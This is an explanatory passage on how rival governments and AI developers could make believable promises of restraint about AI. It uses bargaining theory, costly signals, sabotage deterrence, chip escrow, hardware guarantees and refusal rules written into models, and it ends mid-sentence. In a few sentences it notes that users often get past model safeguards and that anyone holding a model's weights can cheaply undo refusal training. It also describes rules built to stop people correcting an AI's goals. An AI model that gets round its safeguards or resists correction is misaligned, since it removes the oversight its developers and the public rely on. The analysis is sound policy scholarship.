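# Verifiable commitments between AI developers, rival governments and military commands

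## What a promise between rivals must achieve

A verifiable commitment is a promise that the recipient can check in time to respond if it is broken. Governments have long wanted such promises from their enemies in arms control, ceasefires and surrenders, and artificial intelligence (AI) gives them a new reason to want them. A government that expects a rival to gain overwhelming power from AI may prefer to attack while it still can. It would have less reason to attack if it believed the rival's promise of restraint. But the promise has to convince a government that distrusts the rival, and the people who make it may not control the people who would have to keep it.

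The developer is the company or laboratory that builds the most capable AI systems. Its own state can regulate it, buy from it or take over its work, and the rival state watches both. Each government has a command chain, the people through whom an order passes from a leader to those who carry it out. A party's counterpart is the person or office it deals with on the other side. A counterpart may have the authority to bind, which is the recognised right to make a promise on behalf of a state, force or company, but lack the ability to deliver, which is the practical power to make its own side keep that promise. For example, a chief executive can promise that a company will not build a certain system, but does not command the army that buys the company's other products.

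A rival may not distinguish between a company and its government as they themselves do. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States could reassure its adversaries about AI, notes that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program of Google-owned DeepMind, as an extension of American state power, although a private company had built it. A rival that sees a company this way may give little weight to the company's promises.

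### Commitments, threats, contracts and predictions

A commitment is a pledge to do, or not to do, something in the future. It is credible if the recipient expects the sender to keep it. Credibility therefore depends on the recipient, who may doubt a sincere promise or believe a false one. Patell and Guest note that game theorists have a stricter test, under which the recipient believes the promise because keeping it will be the rational choice for the sender when the time comes.

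In lecture notes, the political scientist Branislav Slantchev (2014) defines a threat as a pledge to punish an opponent who acts against one's wishes, and a promise as a pledge to reward one who complies. An assurance is a promise of restraint. Most threats need one to work, because a government that expects to be attacked whatever it does has no reason to give way. Unlike a successful threat, a successful promise must still be carried out, perhaps years later and at a moment when the state would gain by breaking it.

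A contract is a commitment that a court can enforce. No such court exists between states, a condition that scholars of international relations call anarchy, so a promise between them depends on the parties' own incentives and their ability to respond if it is broken. A prediction is weaker still, because a developer that says it does not expect to train a larger model next year has reported a plan and remains free to change it.

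### Why a deal that suits both sides can fail

War destroys things, so there should nearly always be a settlement that leaves both sides better off than fighting. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, the first would win a war 60% of the time, and a war would do damage worth 10 to each. The first can expect 50 from fighting and the second 30, so any division that gives the first between 50 and 70 is better for both. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) asks what stops governments that understand this from agreeing beforehand, and gives two main answers.

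One problem is private information combined with a motive to bluff. Each government knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and each gets a better deal by misrepresenting them. Fearon shows why talk alone cannot solve this problem. If the first state would moderate its demands whenever the second declared itself ready to fight, the second would declare this whether or not it was ready, and the first would learn nothing. In July 1914 Russian officials told Germany that they would not tolerate an Austrian move against Serbia. German leaders discounted the warning because they expected Russia to talk that way in any case; the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

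The Russo-Japanese War of 1904 is closer to the problem of secret technology. Russian leaders were nearly certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan struck at once. Japan had better intelligence and a better idea of how far its army had improved. Announcing this would not have worked, because the Russians had no reason to believe it, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have spoiled the plan. A state with a secret lead in AI is in a similar position, since it may most need to hide the evidence that would persuade its rival.

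Schelling, in *An Essay on Bargaining*, distinguishes deception about facts, such as a buyer lying about their income, from purely tactical fooling. The distinction matters for what evidence can show, because an inspector may be able to count computer chips but cannot observe intentions.

Fearon's other answer is the commitment problem, which arises even when nobody hides anything. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) traces several forms of it to one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. To avoid an attack, the side that is weak now but growing stronger must offer its rival at least as much as the rival could get by fighting today. Much of that offer is future concessions. Once the growing side is strong, it can get more by force than the promise leaves it, so it has a reason to break its word, and the rival can foresee this.

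A worked case makes the mechanism plain. Suppose war destroys a fifth of whatever two states are dividing, and the growing state's chance of winning will rise from 40% to 70% next year and stay there. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 60% of the remaining 80, which is 48. If it waits, the growing state will be able to secure 70% of 80, or 56, and will settle for no less, which leaves at most 44. The declining state does better to fight, even though both governments have all the facts and both know that a fifth of the prize will burn. Had the chance of winning risen only to 60%, waiting would have left 52, and the peace would have held. Powell's general condition for a breakdown is

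δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

where M₁ and M₂ are what the growing and the declining state can each secure by force, B is the value of everything there is to divide, now and later, and δ is the weight that both give to the next period compared with this one. The left side measures the shift in power. The right side is what the two would save by not fighting. War follows when the shift is larger than the saving.

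Good intentions do not remove this problem. Fearon stresses that a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not fear an invasion. Before 1914, Russia might have liked to calm Austria and Germany by promising moderation in the Balkans, but everyone could see that Austria would have to accept a more assertive Russian policy once Russia was stronger. Fearon doubts, however, that this fear alone produced the war. It made Germany more willing to run risks that had other causes.

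More information does not always help, because openness reassures a rival only if the truth is reassuring. Powell objects to accounts that blame war on ignorance alone, and cites the late 1930s, when the British government became more willing to fight as it learned more about what Hitler wanted.

### A running example

Suppose a worried rival would lose 20 by launching a preventive attack, meaning an attack made now because it expects the other side to be stronger later. It would lose 100 if the other side came to dominate it. If the rival holds back and puts the chance of domination at p, its expected loss is 100 × p. It attacks when that loss exceeds 20, which happens when p is above 0.2.

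Patell and Guest derive the same rule in general form: the rival holds back only if p ≤ c/V, where c is the cost of conflict and V the cost of domination. Their p is the chance that a government which is restrained today will have turned aggressive by the time it holds the advantage, because it has new leaders or because power has changed the existing ones. The running example uses p more broadly, for the chance of domination from any cause.

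A promise can work without bringing p down to zero. Patell and Guest list several things a rival may be unsure about: whether AI can deliver such an advantage, whether the United States is on course to get it, and whether the United States would use it. Suppose the rival gives the first a 50% chance, the second 60% if the first is true, and the third 80% if both are true. The product is 24%, which in this example is high enough that the rival attacks. An assurance that lowers the last figure from 80% to 60% brings the product down to 18%, which is low enough that the rival waits, even though it still thinks the United States would probably use the advantage if it got it.

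The threshold depends on how the rival attacks. If the rival would lose only 5 by covert sabotage, sabotage would be worth trying at any p above 5%. The rule also assumes that the attack succeeds. If it stopped the other side's project only half the time, the rival would lose 20 and still face half the original danger, so p would have to exceed 40% for an attack to make sense.

### Why AI raises the stakes

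A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on other states and keep the lead. People fear that AI could confer one largely because they think AI systems will take over AI research. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works at 100 times human pace. Even if research sped up only tenfold overall, a decade of progress at today's pace would fit into a year. In Powell's terms, this is a very large shift in power in a very short time. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's mechanisms to this prospect and finds the commitment problem more dangerous.

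It is unclear whether such an advantage is possible. Patell and Guest point out that its holder would have to reduce the harm from nuclear retaliation to a bearable level, which requires many difficult technical conditions to hold at once. But a rival acts on what it believes, and it would not take much to convince it that the chance is at least 20%.

Hendrycks and colleagues predict that major powers will sabotage any rival AI project that seems close to dominance, and that the expectation of sabotage will deter such projects. They call this condition mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, and claim that it already describes relations between the AI powers. The possible steps escalate from espionage to covert tampering with a model's training, open cyberattacks, missile strikes on datacentres and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. They argue that defence is hard because datacentres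 above ground cannot withstand modern missiles, and underground ones could take three to five times as long to build. The name echoes the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, but MAIM deters by threatening to stop a project before it is finished rather than to retaliate after an attack.

### Would the attacks come?

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the forecast into three steps, with China as the worried rival. ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field. First, China must expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States reaches ASI alone (Delaney gives this 70%). Second, China must act and delay American AI by at least six months (60%). Third, the United States must back down rather than risk a world war (60%). Multiplying these gives about 25%. The figures are one analyst's judgement,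 and Delaney acknowledges that the steps are less independent than the multiplication assumes, since China is more likely to act if it expects Washington to yield.

The reasons behind the middle step matter more than the number. China may fear that strikes on American soil would lead to nuclear war. It may be confident that it could catch up by copying or stealing. There may be no single moment that calls for action, because a developer can expand its computing capacity a little at a time. In the running example, fear of escalation increases the rival's expected loss from attacking, and confidence in catching up lowers p. If that loss is 50 rather than 20, the rival holds back until p passes 50%.

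Another objection is that rivals cannot easily see how far each other's work has advanced. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips and datacentres are poor guides to progress, since better algorithms can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors. Work spread over many laboratories is hard to watch, and a breakthrough could come faster than analysts can report it. A government might then bomb a harmless cloud-computing project or miss a dangerous one. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research institute RAND add that the threat of sabotage may not deter at all, because a state that stops its programme loses about as much as it would if the programme were sabotaged.

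Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that any race for superintelligence carries these dangers, with or without MAIM. They expect the move from automated research to superintelligence to take months or years, long enough to notice. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact red lines, since no state has brought down the American power grid by cyberattack even though nobody has announced precisely what would follow. They add that even a state that kept racing would have to spend heavily on protection, which would reveal its intentions.

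The reply is persuasive about red lines, but it concedes most of the point about observation. Even if poor visibility would trouble any race, a government still has to decide, on thin evidence, whether p is 15% or 25%. Hendrycks and Khoja want inspections and other forms of transparency to steady the system, so their scheme needs believable promises too. Yet they write that states "cannot trust" rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest object that this leaves out the possibility of building such trust deliberately. Delaney thinks some could be built at the margin, but finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could do beforehand that would bind it once normal international pressure no longer applied.

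### The recipient's four questions

A government weighing a rival's promise of restraint must first ask whether the rival means it. An aggressive government would make the same promise as a restrained one, so the recipient will look for acts that require sacrifice.

The receiver also has to judge whether the sender, even if it is sincere today, will still have reason to keep the promise after power has shifted and the officials who made it have left.

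It matters whether the recipient can check a promise, because checking lets a doubtful government wait instead of attacking. Suppose a rival puts the chance of betrayal at 30%, and inspection would catch half of all breaches early enough for it to attack with the usual loss of 20. Its expected loss from waiting is 15 from breaches that inspection misses and 3 from those it catches, for a total of 18. Attacking now would lose it 20, so it waits, even though its doubt is well above the original threshold.

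Finally, the rival must believe that the counterpart can deliver. A president may be sincere and have lasting reasons for restraint, and still fail to control a general or a company. This doubt adds to the others. A rival might be 90% sure that the counterpart is sincere, 90% sure that its motive will last and 90% sure that it can deliver. If the three are independent, the rival is only 73% sure of the promise, and it attacks unless it has some means of checking.

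## Signals whose cost makes a promise believable

A doubtful recipient looks for a costly signal, which is a statement or act that involves a sacrifice. If only a sincere government would make the sacrifice, making it shows sincerity. If a government must make the sacrifice when it breaks its word, the signal also gives it a reason to keep its word when the time comes.

Most work on such signals in international relations starts from the distinction between tying hands and sinking costs in Fearon's (1997) *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*. Leaders tie their hands by arranging to suffer a penalty later if they break a promise or threat. The usual example is a public pledge, because voters may punish a leader who goes back on it. Political scientists call such punishment audience costs. Leaders sink costs by spending something immediately that they can't recover whatever they do later, such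 as the money it takes to mobilise troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this raises the risk of war, because the penalty for backing down will sometimes force them to fight. Fearon admits that real leaders sometimes bluff, and treats this as a puzzle for the theory.

### Four kinds of cost

Fearon's two signals differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on the sender's later actions. The sender incurs a sunk cost immediately, whatever it does next, and a tied-hands cost later, depending on what it does. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) separates these two properties and identifies two more signals. The sender incurs installment costs later, whatever it does. It incurs reducible costs immediately but can recover them by doing what it said it would do.

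An American nuclear base in an allied country shows the difference between sunk and installment costs. Quek puts the sunk cost of building the special infrastructure at existing European airbases at $384 million, and the installment cost of maintaining one base at very roughly $260 million a year. Unlike the construction spending, the yearly payments might stop, so a promise to continue them may need the support of a tied-hands penalty.

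Quek's example of a reducible cost is a bomb shelter, which is expensive to build and does little to win a war, but reduces a government's losses if it carries out a threat to fight. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo. Soviet intelligence also reported that American hospitals had been ordered to prepare for casualties. Khrushchev received that report, along with news of a higher American military alert, just before he proposed a settlement. A promise of restraint needs the opposite incentive, so the sender must recover its money by keeping the peace. Patell and Guest suggest that a state could place assets in escrow with a third party, who would return them only if the state kept its word.

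*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief from CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, applied the four signals to AI before Patell and Guest did. The AI examples in this table come from that brief. The political scientist Dan Reiter traces several ways of tying hands, including the alliance treaty, to Schelling and other Cold War strategists.

| Signal | When the cost falls | Does it depend on later conduct? | Military example | AI example |
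|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Building a base abroad | Building facilities to test AI systems |
| Installment cost | Later | No | Maintaining that base each year | Keeping accounts of the AI chips in datacentres |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: the sender pays if it breaks its word | Signing an alliance treaty | Pledging in public to test AI models |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes: the sender recovers the cost if it keeps its word | Building bomb shelters | Investing in AI models that people can interpret |

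### Do people respond to the cost?

Quek tested all four signals in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults recruited online. Each read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. The description gave the threat one of the four kinds of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). Their average ratings were:

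| Signal | No cost | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A high sunk or tied-hands cost made the threat more believable, but a low one did not. This fits Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may count against the sender, because it suggests that the sender was unwilling to bear the cost of a stronger one. Installment costs had a weak effect, and the rise in credibility from no cost to high cost was not statistically significant. Only reducible costs raised credibility at both the low and high levels.

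The ranking deserves some caution. With the cost set at zero, all four descriptions amount to the same costless threat, yet their average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. Wording alone moved opinion by 1.34 points, more than a high cost did for any signal except the reducible one. At the high cost, tying hands and reducible costs received almost the same rating. In Quek's earlier experiments, people played a signalling game against each other. Senders with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, but receivers were no more likely to give way when senders did so.

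### Why spending money does not reveal restraint

These experiments concern threats, and promises of restraint work differently. A government that cares greatly about a territory will give up more to prove it than one that cares little, so the sincere threatener has more to gain from the signal. But when the message is "we will not dominate you", an insincere sender has more to gain than a sincere one.

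Suppose an attack by the rival would cost any sender 10. A restrained sender wants only to avoid that attack, so the rival's trust is worth 10 to it. An aggressive sender would avoid the same attack and then go on to dominate the rival, which it values at 100, so trust is worth 110 to it. A signal separates the two if the restrained sender would send it and the aggressive one would not. For a sunk cost k, this requires

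(value of trust to the aggressive sender) < k ≤ (value of trust to the restrained sender)

or 110 < k ≤ 10, which no number satisfies. Both senders would pay 8. At 50 the restrained sender would do better to accept the attack, while the aggressive one would still pay. A very expensive gesture of this kind should alarm the rival, because on these assumptions only a government that planned to dominate would find it worth the money.

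Patell and Guest prove that any sunk cost high enough to deter an aggressive sender will also deter a restrained one. Installment costs fail for the same reason. The proof assumes that a payment hurts both senders equally. Giving up a weapon that is useful only for a first strike would hurt an aggressive government more, but it would do so by removing an option rather than by burning money.

A penalty for breaking the promise is more likely to make it believable. The aggressive sender gains 100 more by dominating the rival than by keeping its word, so any penalty above 100 removes its motive to break the promise. With a penalty of 60, it would still come out 40 ahead by dominating the rival, but with a penalty of 120 it would end up 20 worse off.

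Such a penalty makes an aggressive government behave like a restrained one without revealing that it is aggressive. Both kinds of government would accept the penalty, since both want to avoid the attack and neither expects to incur it. Game theorists call this pooling. The rival still doesn't know which kind of government it faces, but it has less need to know. If the rival initially saw a 30% chance that the sender was aggressive, a penalty of 60 would leave p, the chance of domination, at 30%, and the rival would attack. A penalty of 120 that was certain to be imposed would reduce p to zero.

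For the penalty to separate the two, the aggressive sender would have to prefer an attack now to making the promise at all. Patell and Guest find that this takes two conditions, which they express as

m ≥ V + c and r ≥ c

where m is the penalty, V the aggressive sender's gain from domination, c the cost of being attacked, and r what the aggressive sender thinks it would lose by leaving its advantage unused, for instance because the rival might later build equally powerful AI. With V at 100 and c at 10, the penalty must be at least 110 and r at least 10. Suppose m is 120 and r is 15. After making the promise, the aggressive sender would lose 20 by breaking it and 15 by keeping it. An attack now would cost it only 10, so it refuses to promise. The restrained sender loses nothing by keeping its word and accepts.

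Most of the signals on CSET's list do poorly by this standard. Testing facilities and chip accounts cost the same whatever a government later does with its AI, and an aggressive government could pay for both. Chip accounts may still help because they could show a rival what the sender is building, but that benefit comes from the information, not the expense. Investment in interpretable models is also a weaker signal than it looks, since a developer with aggressive aims would want to understand its models too. Patell and Guest raise the same problem with research into making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Developers and governments want that anyway, so paying for it reveals little about whether they will show restraint.

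CSET's purpose was broader than persuading a rival not to start a war. Its case studies cover military autonomy, governments' support for "democratic AI" and companies' releases of language models. A sender usually has less to gain from deception about these matters than from hiding a plan for domination, so smaller costs may be enough to make its promises believable.

### The penalty has to grow and to last

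Patell and Guest argue that AI makes it unusually hard to arrange a sufficient penalty, because the penalty must still deter the sender after it has gained its advantage. They call this the power-shift problem. Suppose two governments agree on a penalty of 120, and advances in AI then raise the value of domination from 100 to 300. An aggressive sender could pay the full penalty and still gain 180. If AI also makes the sender much richer, a penalty that looks ruinous today may become easy to afford.

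The same shift can reduce the penalty for breaking a promise. States usually punish one another by withholding later cooperation, which a government that dominated the others might not need. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, because a government might prefer to outgrow its rivals and keep its good name rather than rule them as a tyrant. They doubt that this would be enough by itself. A record of good conduct is also limited evidence, since it shows only how a state behaved while others could still resist it.

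The type-shift problem is that new leaders or the approach of overwhelming power may change a state's type, which the standard models hold fixed. In this literature, a state's type is the set of characteristics that others cannot observe. Here it means how much the government would want to use its advantage against rivals.

Suppose the rival sees a 10% chance that the present government is aggressive, and a 15% chance that a restrained government will turn aggressive before it has the advantage. The chance that the government is restrained and stays so is 90% of 85%, or 76.5%. That leaves a 23.5% chance of betrayal, which is high enough for the rival to attack. A signal that proved the present government was restrained would lower the chance to 15%, and the rival would wait. If the chance of a later change were 25%, the rival would attack even with that proof.

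A penalty that applies to whoever holds office is more convincing than evidence about current leaders. Patell and Guest see some value in appointing military and political leaders with a record of restraint, but those leaders may leave, or may act differently once they have far more power. Regular diplomacy helps a little more, because each meeting gives the rival fresh evidence about current aims. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage sets a more demanding standard, which is that outsiders should be confident both that a developer or military plans no deliberate harm and that they would notice any change of plan early enough to act.

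### Would anyone punish a broken promise?

A public pledge constrains a leader only if somebody will punish the leader for breaking it. If a penalty of 120 has a 50% chance of being imposed, the sender faces an expected penalty of 60, which was too little to deter a breach in the example. The chance has to be above five in six.

The survey evidence is fairly good for threats. *Is There a Trump Effect?* reports an experiment from the 2016 presidential transition in which Republicans and Democrats disapproved equally of Donald Trump for issuing a threat and backing down. The threatened side seems to understand this too. In *Audience Costs in the Eyes of an Adversary*, an experiment with 1,404 Americans, participants on the threatened side recognised that the other country's leader would suffer politically at home for retreating. The historical evidence is weaker. Quek cites the historian Marc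 Trachtenberg, who studied a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that audience costs had decided any of them.

Even the survey evidence on assurances, which Takei (2025) reviews in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, is divided. Levy and colleagues found in 2015 that Americans disapproved more of a president who entered a conflict after promising to stay out, and Quek found a similar result in 2017. Takei and Phil Paolino then repeated the 2015 study and did not find the effect, which suggests that it may vary with time and circumstances.

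Takei's own experiment instead tested whether Americans would believe foreign countries' promises. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read about a large future military build-up by either China or Japan. Half also read that the build-up could count as a breach of an earlier commitment, either China's to a "peaceful rise" or Japan's to military restraint. All then rated, from 1 to 4, how likely they would be to believe that country's future promises. Reading about the possible breach lowered China's rating by 0.40 points, and the share of people inclined to believe China fell by 18 percentage points. Japan's rating fell from 3.07 to 2.91, and the 5-percentage-point drop in the share inclined to believe it was not statistically significant.

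Takei's experiment kept the build-up the same and varied only whether the country had broken a promise. This makes its design stronger than that of an earlier experiment by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in which the country that had broken its word had also behaved more aggressively. After a broken promise, people trusted China's or Japan's promises less, but they were still about as willing for their government to work with that country. Takei leaves open whether the prospect of losing this trust makes a promise more believable.

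The gap between China and Japan matters for an American promise about AI because, if people are quicker to forgive an ally, the countries whose cooperation the United States needs most may be the least inclined to punish it for betraying China. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking faith with an adversary if doing so appeared to benefit the United States. The earlier experiments were about presidents who took the country into a conflict, which has obvious harms. None of the experiments covered an advantage that would let a country stop caring what others think.

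Law could strengthen the domestic penalty. Patell and Guest suggest requiring the president to consult Congress before using force against a foreign state, so that a leader who went ahead would have to override objections openly. The wording would need care. A bill introduced in 2014 defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is likely to last, more than a week. A first strike with AI-derived weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. Covert action is a larger gap, because people cannot punish a breach they never hear about. The president must normally notify the congressional intelligence committees before covert action begins, but exceptions allow the president to notify only eight congressional leaders, or to explain afterwards.

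### A doubtful rival is easier to reassure

All these signals look weak against a rival that is sure the United States will gain a decisive advantage. Such a rival attacks unless it thinks there is at most a 20% chance that Washington would use the advantage. If its initial estimate is 80%, the signals have to cut that estimate by three quarters.

The rival in the earlier example was also unsure whether such an advantage was possible (a 50% chance) and whether the United States was on course to get it (60%). Multiplied together, these chances come to 30%, so the rival waits as long as it puts the chance of hostile use below about 67%. Several modest measures, each too weak alone, might together lower its estimate from 80% to below that level. Patell and Guest expect real governments to be closer to this case. They add that a rival may think any American lead would be temporary, so the promise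 would have to hold only until the rival caught up.

This help may not last, because progress in AI will settle some of the doubts. If the rival came to put each of the first two chances at 90%, it would wait only if it put the chance of hostile use below 25%, and modest measures would no longer be enough. Signals can do more if they are sent early, and the time they gain could be used to build stronger arrangements.

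Rivals can also misread a signal. CSET warns that companies and governments may send conflicting messages, and that officials may misinterpret a signal if they don't know enough to judge the technology behind it. Even a promise of restraint may alarm a rival. Patell and Guest consider changes to the Pentagon's special access programs, the security rules that protect its most sensitive weapons. The Pentagon could affirm that it would use AI-derived weapons under these rules only in response to aggression, or give Congress fuller reports on them. Either step might reassure a rival, but it might also suggest that such weapons are close. Suppose the step lowers the rival's estimate of hostile use from 80% to 60%, but raises its estimate that the United States is on course for dominance from 60% to 80%. The chance of domination is then 50% × 80% × 60%, or 24%, the same as before the promise.

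## Giving up the ability to break a promise

A government that has exposed itself to a penalty for breaking a promise can still break it and accept the penalty. The government could go further and give up the means of breaking the promise. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee, an act after which breaking the promise is very difficult or impossible. A rival that was sure the act was real would no longer need to guess at the government's present or future motives.

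Schelling explains how a party can gain by limiting its own choices. A buyer values a house at $20,000, and the seller knows it. The buyer wants to pay $16,000, but insisting on that price would not convince the seller. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, and will forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost the buyer over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to them. The seller can see this, and has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

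The seller could defeat the bet by paying the third party a small sum to cancel it. Schelling concludes that a contract with an outsider often just shifts the bargaining to that outsider.

In a promise, unlike the bet, the recipient is the one who can release the sender. Schelling's example is a company's right to be sued, which helps the company because nobody would lend to it or sign a contract with it otherwise. A kidnapper who wants to free a prisoner may have no safe way to do it, because the prisoner cannot make a binding promise to stay silent. States cannot sue each other into keeping the peace, so they may need a physical commitment. For example, two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to make it useless. The devices proposed for AI would place similar limits on chips, weapons and models.

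### Chips in another country

Patell and Guest suggest that a state could place AI chips in escrow. The United States would put many of its chips in a country it had little control over, and keep using them remotely to train and run its models. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

Chips can stay abroad indefinitely because their owner can still use them. If the deposit were money, and the host returned it on a fixed date or when AI passed some milestone, an aggressive government could collect it and attack the next day. To guard against this, the host could keep the money for some years after the milestone, which would give rivals that long to catch up or negotiate.

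The rival would have to check that the chips were really there and that losing them would hurt the sender. It would also have to judge whether the host could resist the sender, which might bribe or threaten it, as with the third party in Schelling's bet. The sender might also retake the chips by force, using the same new weapons that it turned on the rival. Patell and Guest partly answer this by suggesting that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack, so the aggressor would have to strike in two places at once.

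Because of the power-shift problem, the deposit might have to grow with the economy, or include things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. Another drawback of remote access is that the sender could use the chips abroad to develop the advantage that the rival fears, and might not need the chips afterwards.

### Weapons that can only answer an attack

An active shield is a weapon with a built-in constraint that limits or prevents its use for attack. Patell and Guest take the idea from a 1987 work by Eric Drexler. The weapon would fire only if its sensors and software determined that an enemy had attacked. A simpler version uses a geographical limit. A Minuteman III missile, for example, could disable itself on entering the rival's airspace, even if its target was within range. Permissive action links, the locks that stop people from firing nuclear weapons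 without authorisation, are a partial precedent, because they restrain individual officers but not the military as a whole.

The rival would need to know that the constraint was real, that the owner could not remove it, and that the owner was not building unconstrained replacements. Shields would also have to make up a large part of the arsenal, or the owner could attack with the rest. A partial guarantee can still be enough. Suppose the rival sees a 30% chance that the owner will try to dominate it, but the owner's unconstrained weapons would succeed only half the time. The chance of domination is then 15%, and the rival waits, provided that a failed attempt would do it little harm.

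The hardest part to make reliable is the weapon's judgement of whether an attack has happened. The owner would like to be able to make it detect an attack, real or not, and the rival would like to be able to keep it from detecting one. In negotiations, each side would therefore favour criteria that it secretly knew how to fool. A geographical limit should be easier to agree on, because the weapon only has to determine its own location.

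### Assets that lock after a first strike

Automatic degradation would punish a first strike rather than prevent it. A first strike, nuclear or not, is an attack meant to prevent or severely limit retaliation. If credible evidence showed that a state had launched one, a mechanism would lock or destroy some of that state's important assets, for instance by cutting the power to its military datacentres.

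Patell and Guest see a precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Under its snapback clause, any participant could notify the United Nations Security Council of a serious breach. UN sanctions would then return unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Because the sanctions returned by default, nobody could prevent them merely by blocking a vote. The Council could still vote to stop them, and it is hard to decide whether an AI mechanism should have a similar override. A state with overwhelming power might find a way to use the override to escape punishment, but without one a false alarm could be disastrous.

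The rival might have reason to cause that false alarm. It has to hide a real attack from the sensors to defeat an active shield, and jamming them may be enough. To set off automatic degradation, it has to fake an attack by the other side. Forging an authenticated message may be harder than blocking one, but making a radar or seismic sensor detect something that isn't there may be easier than hiding everything from it.

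Accidents are a danger even if nobody cheats. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, notes that under nuclear deterrence, unforeseen events such as unusual weather have nearly caused launches by mistake. If the chance of a false alarm is 2% a year, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 18%. If the alarm destroys assets worth 120, the expected loss is about 22. The restrained sender in the earlier example would lose only 10 if the rival attacked, so it would be better off refusing the device. Locking the assets for a limited time instead of destroying them would reduce the expected loss from false alarms, but it would also weaken the deterrent.

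### Limits built into chips and models

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting the constraint on the AI chips themselves, using flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. The design has two main parts. A guarantee processor on the same device as the AI chip lets others verify claims about what the chip has done and will do. A secure enclosure protects the device. A treaty might, for example, require the processor to block any training run above an agreed size.

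*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that such a device is preferable to a human inspector because rival governments may not agree on anyone they would all trust with detailed access to their AI programmes. The hardware would be open source, so each government could study the design. It would also let a developer show what it was doing without revealing how. Engineers could choose anything from software changes to custom hardware, but would have to trade security against speed of deployment. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop.

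Even if the design is open, the rival would still have to check that the factory had built the chips to that design, that nobody had tampered with them, and that the sender had no large stock of ordinary chips elsewhere. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, treat trust between governments as a prerequisite separate from the engineering. Limits on computation are also imprecise. Dangerous abilities may emerge as a by-product of general ability, so a developer might have to remove them deliberately.

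Developers could instead train their models to refuse. A model specification sets out how a developer wants its AI system to behave. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into American specifications, since the United States has already pledged such respect in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China. They compare the proposal to treaty-following AI. A system that followed the UN Charter would have much the same rule.

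In the modest version of this proposal, the government signals its commitment but can still change the specification later. It could make changes difficult to hide by adopting a public process for them, require audits whenever somebody removed the rule from a model, and let as few people as possible use the altered version.

In the ambitious version, every American AI system would refuse to help dominate another country, whoever gave the order. Nobody knows how to guarantee this. Users often get models to do things the developers tried to prevent. And anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. So the rival would have to check that nobody had retrained the model since the inspection.

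### Research, successors and bad rules

A model that always refused to design weapons could still do research with military uses. If it discovered a stronger material or a better battery, human engineers could put the discovery into a weapon without its help. Hardware that removed only the most threatening abilities would leave the same gap. Closing that gap might require a developer to keep its models out of a great deal of useful science.

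Models also help to build their successors. Patell and Guest consider a rule under which a model refuses to help build any new model that lacks the same rule. The rule would have to work almost perfectly. If each generation had a 95% chance of preserving it, there would be about a 23% chance that it had been lost after five generations. If losing the rule led to domination, that risk would be enough for the rival in the running example to attack. New generations could also come quickly if AI took over AI research.

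A rule that did last would also be dangerous, because its makers might have chosen badly. Many researchers think people must be able to correct an AI system's goals to prevent accidents, and making a rule permanent would mean deliberately removing that ability. The same technique could preserve a malicious rule as easily as a good one.

The power to bind oneself can also invite coercion. If rivals knew that the United States could make such commitments, they might demand ones that went far beyond respect for sovereignty. Schelling makes the same point about the secret ballot. Voters cannot sell their votes because they cannot prove how they voted, but the same secrecy protects them from anyone who would force them to vote a certain way.

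### Programs that read each other

Game theorists have asked what promises could achieve if each side could see exactly how the other would decide. In the model that Tennenholtz (2004) sets out in *Program Equilibrium*, the players do not choose their actions directly. Each submits a computer program that can read the other player's program and then chooses an action. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own:

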